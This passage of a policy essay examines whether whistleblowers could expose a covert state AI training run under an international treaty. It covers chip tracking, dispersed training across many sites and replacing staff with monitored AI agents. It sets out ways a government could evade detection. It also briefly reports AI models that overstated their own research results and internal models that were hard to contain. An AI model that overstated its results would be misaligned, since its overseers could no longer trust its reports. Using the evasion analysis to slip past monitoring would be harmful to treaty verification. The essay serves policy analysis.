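A harder problem is that reports may come too late. If the inspectorate needs six months to vet a report and gain access, only reports from the first 18 months can stop the project. For 500 people, this delay alone reduces the chance of a useful report from 63 to 53 percent. Many engineers might also join late or learn the project's purpose only when the main run begins. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a run after its owners have trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Other governments could still use that information to decide whether to keep restricting their own AI projects.

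How high the odds of exposure need to be is a political decision. Daley compares it with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Those numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and did not come directly from the science of detecting explosions. A 17 percent chance of exposure might deter a government that had much to lose from a scandal, but it would do little to reassure a rival that feared the finished model could give the cheater a lasting advantage.

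### A training run compared with a missile programme

The training project in this example employs only 3 to 6 percent as many people as Melman's secret missile programme, and its staff would have more trouble recognising the violation. Anyone who moves a 63-foot missile can see what it is, but server racks look the same in a forbidden data centre as in a legal one. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

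Even an engineer who worked on the model might not know that the training run was illegal. Managers could tell her that the inspectorate had approved it or that another team was responsible for declaring it. Such cover stories, like those used in Soviet laboratories, could reduce the number of engineers and researchers who know about the violation from the example's 350 to a few dozen. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to read what their employer has declared about their own work.

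A hidden missile needs guards and crews as long as it exists, but a government can store a finished model on a few drives and return the chips to legal work. The main evidence may then be gone within days. But the government would need chips again to use the model on a large scale, and the people who ran it would become new witnesses.

A government could hide chips before registration, much as Melman's Team B would have hidden missiles before inspectors arrived. In both cases, the people who made the hidden items broke no rule. But few companies make such chips, so those companies' sales records may show that some are missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. An insider at a supplier could help without knowing what the chips were for. For instance, a clerk might know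 that 10,000 went to a ministry that declared none.

In some ways, AI engineers would be better witnesses than missile workers. Many publish their research and know colleagues abroad, and they could carry documents out on a memory card.

### Dispersing the chips

The government could also use dispersed training, which leaves no single building to discover. Small groups of chips in many places train copies of the same model and regularly combine their results over the internet. MIRI's draft treaty forbids linking small groups of chips to get around its 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that this ban might be hard to enforce, because an evader caught with one small site could deny that it belonged to a network.

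Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated this kind of training and concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed every major proposed limit with ordinary internet connections. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much this way as on a single cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the method keeps improving, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

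Spreading a covert training run across hundreds or thousands of sites would hide it from satellites but require more people to buy, install and maintain the equipment. Rahman counts each of these workers as a possible informant. A single secure building might need only a small team. He rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups but rates their effectiveness against states as low, because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another government's project.

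MIRI is more confident. It thinks a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that an evader could never be sure that no visiting technician would report it. It expects this, together with chip tracking and inspections, to make secrecy highly unlikely. But Rahman's own estimates range from two sites for a training run at the draft treaty's limit to several thousand for one a hundred times larger. A government that slightly exceeded the limit would therefore need few technicians.

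The technicians might also have nothing suspicious to report, because each site would look legal by itself. If 5,000 of them worked on the network for two years without knowing its purpose, the chance that any of them would expose it would be between 1 and 6 percent, based on the rate for the whole Soviet workforce. The inspectorate could raise that chance by publishing signs of a dispersed network, such as one customer renting many small rooms for AI chips under different names.

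MIRI has proposed changing the treaty's definition of a cluster to count the chips' memory as well as their speed. This would force an evader to use about five times as many sites, which would create more potential witnesses. But the change would help most if some of them knew that their site was part of a network.

### Published estimates of the odds

*Introducing Plan A*, from July 2026, summarises a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. The forecasters think the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records. They estimate that a government hiding the remaining 1.5 percent for a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

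The AI Futures Project gives a covert project in this scenario less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. This doesn't imply a 90 percent chance of detection, since a project with a 90 percent chance of staying hidden and a 10 percent chance of progressing fast enough would also fit the estimate. A reader of the group's blog objected that a government might cheat without expecting to win, because the agreement would still slow its rival.

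In this scenario, chip controls could make insiders more useful. If a shortage of chips stretches the project from two years to ten, the same 500 people have five times as long to report it. At the low Soviet rate, the chance of at least one report rises from 13 to 50 percent. This assumes that insiders do not become more loyal or more frightened over the years, and that other governments can keep the controls in place for a decade.

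None of these forecasts includes separate odds that an insider would expose the project, and researchers' general judgements differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, while Rahman expects whistleblowers to be of little use against a state.

### Replacing staff with AI agents

A government could reduce the number of witnesses by giving much of the work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that agents could keep secrets better than people, because a manager can monitor everything an agent reads and writes, erase its memory and stop it from leaving the building. According to the essay, a very small group of scientists could direct thousands of agents while other AI systems watched the remaining staff for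 signs of disloyalty.

In the worked example, if AI agents replaced nine-tenths of the 350 engineers and researchers, the number of people who knew the run's purpose would fall from 500 to 185. Over two years, the chance of at least one report would fall from 63 to 31 percent at the assumed rate, and from 13 to 5 percent at the low Soviet rate. The real drop could be larger, because the government would keep the people it trusted most.

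Evidence from 2026 makes this plausible for much of the engineering. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Jarred Sumner, describes converting a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Conversion suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Research has been harder to automate. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and the other 2 percent, and both overstated their results.

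This weakness may not help the inspectorate much, because a government can break a compute limit with methods that others have already published. It would need new ideas only if it wanted to overtake the leading developers. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, so staffing estimates based on 2024 models may soon be too high.

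It is harder to replace the technicians who install chips and repair cooling systems, the guards who protect the building, and the officials who approve the money. In the example, 150 of the people who know the purpose do such work. A government could hide the purpose from more of them, but someone would still have to explain to the electricity company why the building needed 15 megawatts.

A smaller staff also gives each insider a fuller view of the project. An engineer who directs a thousand agents may know as much as several department heads once did, so one defector could reveal nearly everything. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources "more important, not less". It predicts that AI will flood intelligence services with false information and may make electronic messages less secure. But it also warns that counterintelligence services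 could use AI to predict where a foreign officer will meet a source. A leak would also be easier for the government to trace if only 50 people knew the secret.

### AI employees who have spoken out

People who work on advanced AI have often criticised their employers in public. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism of safety risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They did not feel safe enough to sign openly, even though they faced nothing worse than losing a job or being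 sued.

Such warnings have continued. Fist and colleagues discuss a more recent letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced systems. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It also reported that these models were far more powerful than either company's public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

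The Axios report is closer to what an inspectorate would need, because it describes systems that the companies had not released. It also supports MIRI's argument that people who build advanced AI may fear it enough to want someone to stop them. A government that needed hundreds of experienced engineers might struggle to avoid hiring anyone with such fears.

Still, warnings from employees of open companies are weak evidence that insiders would expose a secret state project. These employees can resign and find similar work elsewhere, and newspapers want to hear from them. Most of those who spoke out warned about companies whose existence and general aims are public, which is much less dangerous than revealing the location of a secret government building. The companies also hire mainly for talent, while a security service would put loyalty first and could threaten an engineer's family.

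A government planning a covert training run can use public warnings to screen its staff. It can exclude anyone who has signed an open letter or criticised an employer, and ask applicants about their views on AI risk. The engineers most likely to report the run may therefore never hear of it, and those who do join will have learned to hide their doubts.
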